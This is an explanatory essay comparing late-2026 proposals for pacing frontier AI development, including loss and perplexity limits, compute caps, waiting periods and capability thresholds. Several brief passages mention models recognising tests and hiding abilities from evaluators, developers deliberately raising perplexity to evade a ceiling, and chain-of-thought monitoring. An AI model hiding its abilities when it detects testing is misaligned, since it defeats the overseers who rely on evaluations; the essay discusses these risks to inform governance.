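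Developers have to keep the test text out of the training data, because a model can score well on a passage it has memorised. The measurement is otherwise easy. Pre-training adjusts the model to reduce prediction error, so even an unfinished copy that cannot follow instructions gives a meaningful score. The test also takes little compute, since a model with 80 billion active parameters needs about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP to read 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of a 10^25 FLOP training run.

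The error also reflects the quality of the methods. jianyuh (2026), a blogger who took notes on a Microsoft technical report, describes how the company's engineers use a scaling law to measure this:

loss = E + A / C^α

C is the training compute, E is the error that no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants fitted to earlier runs. When engineers try a new method, they work out how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the new one needs 10^25, the efficiency gain is a factor of 1.3.

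The main advantage of limiting loss instead of compute is that governments would not have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, by the AI developer Magic, gives an extreme example of such improvement. It reports that a Magic model trained with 10^23 FLOP had a lower loss on held-out mathematics problems than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading model with published weights, and it puts the reduction in compute at 127-fold. If Magic's claims about its own product are right, a loss limit at DeepSeek's level would have caught this run, which was ten times smaller than the smallest run the MIRI treaty would ban outright.

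### The published values and the proposal

OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft soon added two scores from the same test, which Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, had OpenAI's permission to use. Microsoft's models split text into tokens the same way as OpenAI's. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores and notes that Microsoft reported them itself.

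| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-1 Base | 0.878 | 42% | None given |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | Close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| An OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
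| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further large changes, of unknown kind |

The third column gives each score as a geometric average, assuming natural logarithms. The step from 0.76 to 0.68 is as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though the differences look small.

Microsoft's result may be another case where loss is more informative than compute. Faisal cites a Business Insider report that Suleyman told employees MAI-2 outperformed the model behind GPT-5.6 with about a quarter of the training compute. Nobody has verified this independently. If true, a compute cap could have allowed one of two similar models and blocked the other.

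Pachocki bases his case for urgency on mathematics. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions began to come one after another. He thinks models could make similarly sudden progress in pre-training research as soon as 2027. Better models would then find ways to lower the loss, which would produce still better models. The loss of OpenAI's models already fell steeply in 2026, though OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only slightly to automation.

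A limit on loss would apply whether people or AI had found the improvement, so regulators would not have to determine how much of a laboratory's research AI was doing. METR's staff found that hard to establish even from inside Anthropic.

Pachocki expects the usual ways of checking a model's behaviour to become less reliable as loss approaches 0.68 to 0.70, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to have people search their safety cases for flaws, by the time anyone first uses them. He named no value for the first common limit. His example of the monitoring milestone that would lift it is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

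The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the essay. thezvi quotes two members of METR's staff who also welcomed it. Ajeya Cotra calls perplexity a natural measure to set limits on. Tenobrus, speaking personally, is unsure that perplexity is exactly right but prefers it to compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from gains in compute efficiency.

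### Tokenisers and bits per byte

The score depends partly on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers use different tokenisers, and a model that reads text in shorter pieces has less to predict at each step. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's models would therefore seem closer to a common limit than they were.

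Engineers can correct for this by dividing the error by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the tokeniser. A byte is the storage space of one ordinary English letter. Log-perplexity is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, so the conversion to the more familiar bits includes a factor of ln 2, or 0.693:

bits per byte = nats per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

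Suppose two models both score 0.80 nats per token. One has tokens that average 4 bytes and the other 3.5:

0.80 / (0.693 × 4) ≈ 0.29

0.80 / (0.693 × 3.5) ≈ 0.33

Both models scored 0.80 nats per token, but the second is the worse predictor. It would have to score 0.70 nats per token to match the first one's 0.29 bits per byte. Two companies with equally good models can therefore report different scores, one 0.80 and the other 0.70, which is the edge of Pachocki's window.

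The difference also creates a loophole. johnwlambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can lower perplexity just by changing the size of the vocabulary, the set of tokens a model can use. Under a ceiling, a developer would instead be tempted to switch to longer tokens, which would raise the reported error and allow training to continue. Setting the limit in bits per byte closes this loophole.

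Several OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They seem right about the arithmetic. Suleyman also suggests bits per byte for future comparisons, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* already uses the unit. Davidmanheim still complains that rivals should not have to explain why a rule needs adjusting before it is fair to them.

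Choosing the test text is a harder problem. Pachocki admits that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. The size of an improvement can also depend on the text. Magic's estimated saving over Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia, was 15-fold on mathematics problems but 35-fold on another test set. Developers who agree on the unit could therefore still dispute whose model was closer to the limit.

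### What post-training adds

A limit on pre-training loss does not restrict post-training, which produced o1's large gains in reasoning. thezvi points out that loss on OpenAI's own curve changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly below GPT-4's loss, the agreement would have done little to prevent GPT-5.2. Loss began to fall substantially again only with GPT-5.3.

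In defence, Pachocki argues that pre-training creates abilities and later methods draw them out. GPT-4 could already make good use of step-by-step reasoning, he says, and this encouraged OpenAI to develop the reasoning models. If he is right, holding loss constant would eventually limit what post-training could achieve, but reaching that point could take a long time. OpenAI was still finding new abilities in models of roughly GPT-4's loss nearly three years later, so a regulator who tested a base model at the loss limit would learn little about what developers might later get it to do.

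Developers also partly choose where pre-training ends. Microsoft AI (2026) describes a "mid-training" stage that puts more emphasis on science, mathematics and code before reinforcement learning begins. Prediction error on held-out code would probably be lower after that stage. If the rule did not specify when to measure, a developer could report the earlier error and move more of its training into the later stage.

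Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, asks whether the limit would leave all post-training unrestricted. He also argues that developers would keep discovering better methods while holding their models at the limit, so a country that stole those methods or left the agreement could move ahead suddenly. He would rather cap the compute used for research or make developers wait before deploying new models. A loss limit would not loosen as methods improved, but it is weak here because breaking it in secret would take fewer chips every year.

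### What a given value means

Abilities have so far appeared in order as loss fell, but people matched them to particular loss values only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's loss curve. Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance, but he sees it as a reason to watch loss, because ability tests cover only dangers that someone has thought of, and the next model may do something nobody is testing for.

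This is a good argument for caution as loss approaches a value no model has reached, but it is much weaker support for any particular limit. A regulator can say that 0.70 is lower than any loss OpenAI has linked to a known ability, but has no evidence that 0.70 is dangerous or that 0.75 is safe. thezvi doubts that lower loss necessarily caused the jump in mathematics, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time. PYMNTS reports a narrower objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

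The significance of a given fall in loss is also uncertain, because nobody knows E, the part of the error that no model could remove. Suppose the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. If E is 0.40, the removable error has fallen from 0.36 to 0.30, or by a sixth. If E is 0.65, it has fallen from 0.11 to 0.05, or by more than half. Pachocki expects small improvements in perplexity to bring larger increases in intelligence as models get close to E. A safety margin of 0.02 might therefore be generous if E is 0.40 but far too small if E is 0.65.

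The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. He adds that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the graph may not correct for this. The newer vocabulary is about twice as large, and larger vocabularies usually have longer tokens and therefore a higher error per token. An uncorrected change would hide some of the improvement after GPT-4, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was.

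Part of the flat stretch is probably real, because OpenAI put less compute into pre-training GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by rescoring its old base models, in bits per byte, on a larger and more varied set of texts. If the curve kept its shape, the flat stretch would be much less likely to be an artefact.

### Loss compared with compute and ability tests

| | Training compute | Pre-training loss | Dangerous-capability tests |
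|---|---|---|---|
| When it is known | Before training | Roughly before training, precisely during it | With confidence only near the end |
| What an outsider needs to check it | Records of chips, power and running time | The base model and a secret test text | The finished model, expert testers and often weeks |
| How closely it follows danger | Loosely, and less each year as methods improve | More closely for general ability, but without post-training | Most closely, when the test is valid |

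Developers can often predict loss before a large run. *MAI-Thinking-1*, by finisky, describes how Microsoft trains a series of increasingly large models to predict performance at full size. These predictions can fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* cites a report that some of OpenAI's changes to pre-training worked in small models but did not carry over well to larger ones, and that this contributed to GPT-4.5's disappointing results.

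Engineers can read the loss as often as they like during the run, so a model cannot improve much unnoticed. A ceiling on loss therefore needs a much smaller allowance for growth between tests than a limit on time horizons does. Inspectors would still have to predict further drops in loss, because it often falls faster near the end of a run, when engineers make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model.

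Outsiders would find loss easier to check than an ability but harder to check than compute. Two inspectors who run the same model on the same text should get almost exactly the same loss, which is rarely true of ability tests. But they need access to the model to measure its loss, whereas they can look for the chips and electricity that a large training run uses without that access. Inspectors who rely on loss would still have to count chips to find secret runs, and would have to make sure that a developer had not given them a weaker copy of the model.

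Outsiders currently cannot check OpenAI's scores, and rival developers have published little. thezvi would like Anthropic and Google to release their figures even if nobody can yet compare them across companies, because changes between one company's successive models are informative. Anthropic may be unable to do so until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contains equivalent scores, but he says he has no inside information.

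### What a shared test set would need

Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's only because OpenAI gave it access to a private test, and Suleyman calls this a special case. OpenAI's code would make a poor permanent standard because rivals would have to trust that OpenAI had never trained on anything similar, and OpenAI would have to show it to them. An independent body would need to assemble the texts and would probably have to commission new ones that had never been online.

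The body would also have to keep the texts secret, because a developer that wanted to stay under a ceiling would have a reason to make its model look worse. Stein-Perlman thinks it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures are easier to game, but he agrees that sabotage is trivial when the developer knows the test. Some tricks would work even if the test were secret, such as making the model less confident in all its predictions, which raises perplexity without changing which token the model ranks first. Inspectors could undo that by rescaling the probabilities before they calculate perplexity.

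Secrecy makes it harder to keep the test out of the training data. Microsoft AI removes common evaluation material from its own data, but a developer cannot search for passages it has never seen. Someone from the independent body would have to search the training data inside the company, and developers resist giving that access. The test should also exclude text written by AI, because it would give the company whose model wrote it an advantage, or a handicap if the test is used to enforce a ceiling.

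The mixture of subjects matters as much as secrecy. In the combined score that jianyuh describes, Microsoft gives code a weight of 50 percent, science and engineering 17.5 percent, mathematics 17.5 percent, general text 10 percent and other languages 5 percent. If a model's loss on science fell by 0.10, the combined score would fall by only 0.0175. A model might become much better at virology and hardly change the score. Regulators could set a separate limit for each subject, so that averaging could not hide progress in one of them.

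Everyone would then have to run the test the same way: before post-training, in bits per byte, and with an agreed amount of preceding text, because a model usually predicts better with more context. The texts would still become less suitable as passages leaked or the world's writing changed. To replace them while keeping the limit equally strict, the independent body would have to score the same older models on both the old set and the new one, so it or the developers would need to keep those models.

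## Rules that combine the measures, and who proposes them

Compute limits can apply early and ability tests track danger more closely, so a regulator could use both. The result would depend on whether a developer has to stop when a model exceeds either limit or only when it exceeds both.

By the end of November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, several of their critics and two members of Congress had proposed ways to slow or stop AI development. They disagree about what to measure and whom to trust to measure it.

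### Sequential and parallel rules

In a sequential rule, the developer must test any model that exceeds an input limit, and stop it if the test finds a dangerous ability. In a parallel rule, the developer may not exceed the input limit at all, and must also stop a model below the limit if a test finds a dangerous ability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the input limit misses 10 percent of dangerous models and the test misses 20 percent. If the errors are independent, the sequential rule catches a dangerous model only when both measures do:

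0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

It misses the other 28 percent, which is worse than either measure alone. The parallel rule misses a dangerous model only when both measures do:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

The parallel rule misses just 2 percent, but it stops many more harmless models. Suppose the input limit would wrongly stop 30 percent of harmless models and the test 10 percent. Out of 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, the average results would be:

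| Rule | Dangerous models missed (of 10) | Harmless models stopped (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Input limit alone | 1 | 27 |
| Test alone | 2 | 9 |
| Sequential | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Parallel | 0.2 | 33.3 |

The parallel rule catches more dangerous models than the sequential rule, but it also stops about 12 more harmless models for each extra dangerous one. That trade-off may be justified if a dangerous model could cause an irreversible catastrophe, but may not be if it would only help criminals write better phishing emails.

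But the errors are probably not independent. A small model made capable by a new training method can stay below the input limit, and testers may not yet know how to bring out everything it can do. A developer that hides some of its chips may also hide its best model from the testers. If the test missed every dangerous model that the input limit missed, the parallel rule would miss 10 percent instead of 2, and the sequential rule would miss 20 percent instead of 28.

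The errors might also offset each other. Very large models may be the best at recognising a test and hiding an ability, but they are also the models an input limit is most likely to stop. In that case, the parallel rule could miss fewer than 2 percent.

A regulator would struggle to find out which pattern holds. A sequential rule doesn't require anyone to test models below the input limit, so the regulator learns little about which of those models are dangerous. If the rule is parallel, nobody trains models above the limit, and the regulator never learns how many would have been harmless.

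Anthropic proposed a sequential rule in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rule would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside testers would examine their models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and a government agency could block a model. The financial conditions spare small companies, but they also exempt more models from testing. A start-up that spent $300 million a year and had few customers could train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP without these tests.

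MIRI's draft treaty is closer to a parallel rule because it bans large training runs outright and also lets inspectors pause a permitted run if the model's abilities look worrying.

A rule can also begin with the capability test. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes an "if-then" rule for automated AI research. If such research passed a threshold that analysts linked to severe risks, the government would give companies incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing applications. Developers would face no restriction until there was evidence of danger, but the government would have to notice that evidence in time.

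### Amodei's thresholds and waiting period

Dario Amodei used to see little point in slowing down. In his September essay, he says the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so safety researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He now thinks researchers have plenty to study in current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because of the attack on Hugging Face and the acceleration of AI progress since the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's help with research.

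*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The other two principles would limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the most advanced models can progress.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, under the last principle, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds. Regulators would block the training or deployment of a model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to caps on computing power, but he proposes no values for the thresholds.

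This preference fits his wider view that the danger depends heavily on how carefully companies build AI. A compute cap stops careful and careless developers alike, while a threshold tied to safeguards lets the careful ones continue. Anthropic's June framework adds that regulators should eventually replace its FLOP threshold with one based on ability, because efficiency is rising. Rising efficiency is a stronger argument against a fixed cap on training runs than against a cap on all the compute a company uses for research.

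Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He would limit self-improvement with a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, but could use it for safety work. The agency could extend the wait.

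Amodei chose a waiting period because AI can take part in research to very different degrees. Companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, and he sees no danger in that. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human understanding, and the successor might do the same. A waiting period separates these extremes by date, so nobody has to estimate how much of the research AI is doing. Regulators would still have to judge whether a model was significantly more capable and whether a particular job counted as improving the next model.

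Anthropic is trying a much shorter wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### How much time a wait would buy

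Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematical statistician, calls the 14-day offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its own AI. Six waits of 14 days would give a total delay of 84 days, which he considers a generous estimate because it assumes that research stops during each wait.

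In practice, people and older models would keep working. A simple formula allows for this:

delay per generation = wait × (1 − 1/s)

Here s is how many times as fast research goes with the new model as with the previous one. If the new model doubles the speed, a 14-day wait delays research by seven days, because the new model would do the same work in half the time. Over six generations, the delay adds up to 42 days. If each new model makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the total is 14 days. A 90-day wait would delay research by 45 days per generation in the first case and 15 in the second.

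The wait therefore has the most effect when AI speeds up research the most. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should find such a rule acceptable, since it would hardly affect them if they are right.

Simulations by the same group give delays of similar size. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the median results:

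| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the simulation, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures depend on the group's own model of AI progress and are very uncertain. The results for the longer wait also assume that it applies to every small improvement in an AI model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significant ones.

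Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, without first asking rivals for guarantees.

### What the AI Futures Project would measure

Lifland disagrees with Amodei's choice of capability thresholds over limits on research compute. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) explains the group's objections to a closely related rule that would make a company halt development if auditors find its safety case unconvincing.

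One objection is that such a rule may stop a company too late. By the time a model is close to the limit, thieves who would not obey the rule may be able to steal it or the methods for building it. A promise to stop later is less convincing to other governments than stopping now. The rule could also give a company a reason to avoid any experiment in which its model might misbehave.

Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let work continue. Companies might then carry on with dangerous development with official approval.

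The AI Futures Project prefers measures that leave less room for argument. Its August proposal would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power for serving outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. A company with a million chips could then use at most 50,000 to make its models more capable.

Auditors inside the company would check what the chips were doing. To close obvious loopholes, the company would have to agree not to train on its customers' data or buy data generated by other companies' AI. It would also have to publish its safety research, including most of the code. Any advance it made with those chips would then also go to its competitors, so auditors would not have to separate safety research from capability research. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the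 results less useful.

This proposal combines an input limit with ability tests in another way. It limits the company's computing power, while regulators test its models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the required shares if progress is too fast. An inaccurate test would make the adjustment wrong, but the limit would still apply.

Westover suggests several stricter measures that governments could adopt immediately and combine. Governments could bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or any model made after January 2026. They could also cut the computing power used for AI research to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or to zero.

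Research on past advances casts some doubt on this approach. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop each of 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. His figures may understate the effect of capping a company's total research compute, because such a cap would reduce the number of projects it could attempt as well as their size. The compute needed for the more demanding improvements was also doubling every year, so a cap might have more effect in future. Still, a company whose researchers had good ideas could probably make some progress with very few chips.

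The AI Futures Project says in its August post that a limit set at a fixed share of computing power would gain most of its extra time while models were still fairly weak, even though time is more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and can also help with safety. The limit also would not make a company withdraw a model it had caught misbehaving.

For these reasons, the group's long-term ideal is closer to Amodei's than its criticism suggests. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum. In its August post, the group gives an illustrative limit of about a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per company per month, which it admits is enormously high. The group thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature for such a rule today, and that governments should not wait for it before slowing AI down.

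### Limits relative to human ability

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

They argue for limits because an AI might have bad aims, and because even a perfectly aligned one might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the ability to monitor and align models will limit progress first. He thinks that soon afterwards society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should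 be.

Altman and Brockman would measure ability with perplexity, the metric Jakub Pachocki proposed a week earlier, alongside other evaluations. But perplexity has no natural human reference point, so the other evaluations would have to compare models with people. That comparison would be difficult, as it is for any "human level" rule, because models' abilities are so uneven.

The first threshold would avoid some of this difficulty, since developers could pass it by showing that they can monitor their models, without anyone having to place those models on a human scale. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the post, like Pachocki's essay, does not specify a first limit or say who would check compliance, and that it does not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

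Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also use human ability as the standard, but they propose a permanent ban. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). It would also pause advanced AI development until the United States had comprehensive federal regulations.

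A court applying that standard would also face the problem of uneven abilities. The pause makes this problem less urgent because it would restrict development before anyone had built a model that clearly met the definition. Deciding which models count as "advanced" matters more for the pause, and a regulator might well use a compute threshold to do so.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Quantity | Moment of measurement | Checker | Consequence |
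|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: capability thresholds | Abilities, weighed against safeguards | When training or internal use begins, and before release | Government agency or licensed testers, with evaluators inside the company | Regulators can block training, internal use or release |
| Amodei: waiting period | Days since a much more capable model finished training | After training | Evaluators inside the company could check; an agency can extend the wait | No use in improving future models for 60 to 90 days, except safety work |
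| Altman and Brockman | Perplexity and other evaluations, relative to people | Before developers pass each threshold | None named | Developers must show sufficient safeguards; no penalty named |
| AI Futures Project | Share of computing power by purpose, or age of models used in research | Continuously | Auditors inside the company | Less computing power for capability research, or older models only |
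| Häggström | None | Now | None | Companies stop, whatever their rivals do |
| Sanders and Casar | Whether AI surpasses human intellectual capabilities | Pause applies before further development | None named by Common Dreams | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause until federal rules exist |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training compute and number of chips | Before and during training | International inspectors | No training run above 10^24 FLOP |
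| Hardwired pause | Number of chips that can train frontier models | When factories make chips | Inspectors at factories and data centres | No new chips of this kind |

### Disagreements about the measure and about trust

Westover imagines a "magic box" that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. The box is a good way to sort these disagreements, because the ones it would settle come from doubts about tests or the people who run them, and any others must have another cause.

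Amodei and OpenAI both want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing a capability threshold, and Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure. They differ mainly over who should decide. OpenAI's post relies on standards shared by developers, while Amodei wants binding law because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. However, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September he also urged companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislators worked on a law.

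The box would address only some of the AI Futures Project's concerns. Auditors could no longer misjudge a model or give in to pressure, but someone could still steal the model, and a company might still find that it is too close to the danger to stop in time.

The group also disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei expects a large benefit from an extra year or two, while Lifland thinks many years of slower progress are necessary to make the risk very small. Measuring AI ability would not settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on how hard the safety research is. It would not satisfy Häggström either, who wants companies to stop before anyone has located the danger.

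Trust matters even for rules that apply to a single company in its own country. A government can place evaluators inside the company, protect whistleblowers, punish violations and require the company to write down its tests and cut-offs in advance. These powers let it hold the company to tests the company designed itself.

Critics doubt that governments will use such powers well, or even get them. In his response to Amodei's essay, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document for California's law and keeps another as its real policy. He expects less careful companies to find legal risk reports easy to game, and says evaluators have not received the full access companies promised. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. Common Dreams describes that bill as an industry draft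 that would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models.

A simpler measure might help with these complaints, which a better ability test would not answer. The AI Futures Project argues that it is easier for an outsider to prove that a company used too many chips for research than to prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A limit on computing power would also make it harder for a government to punish a company it disliked, because the same number would apply to every company.

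Rival states trust each other less, and no authority can force either side to comply. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a capability threshold, and an American company reported that its unreleased model was below it. Chinese inspectors would want to test the model themselves and to be sure it was the company's best. Both governments would hesitate to allow such inspections, since they would expose some of their most valuable technology.

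Counting chips requires no such access, which is why MIRI's treaty and the hardwired pause start with hardware. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year after an American halt. If Lifland is right about the time needed, the slowdown would have to last many years, which would require an agreement with China that each side could verify. Verification would be hard without a measure like chip counts that doesn't depend on such access.

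But some inputs are nearly as hard to verify as abilities. Checking what share of the chips in a building is used for safety work is harder than counting them, because it requires knowing what the programs are for. It is also hard to check whether staff have respected a waiting period, even though a model's age is easy to record. The AI Futures Project warns that if two governments signed an agreement before they had reliable tools for such checks, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time.
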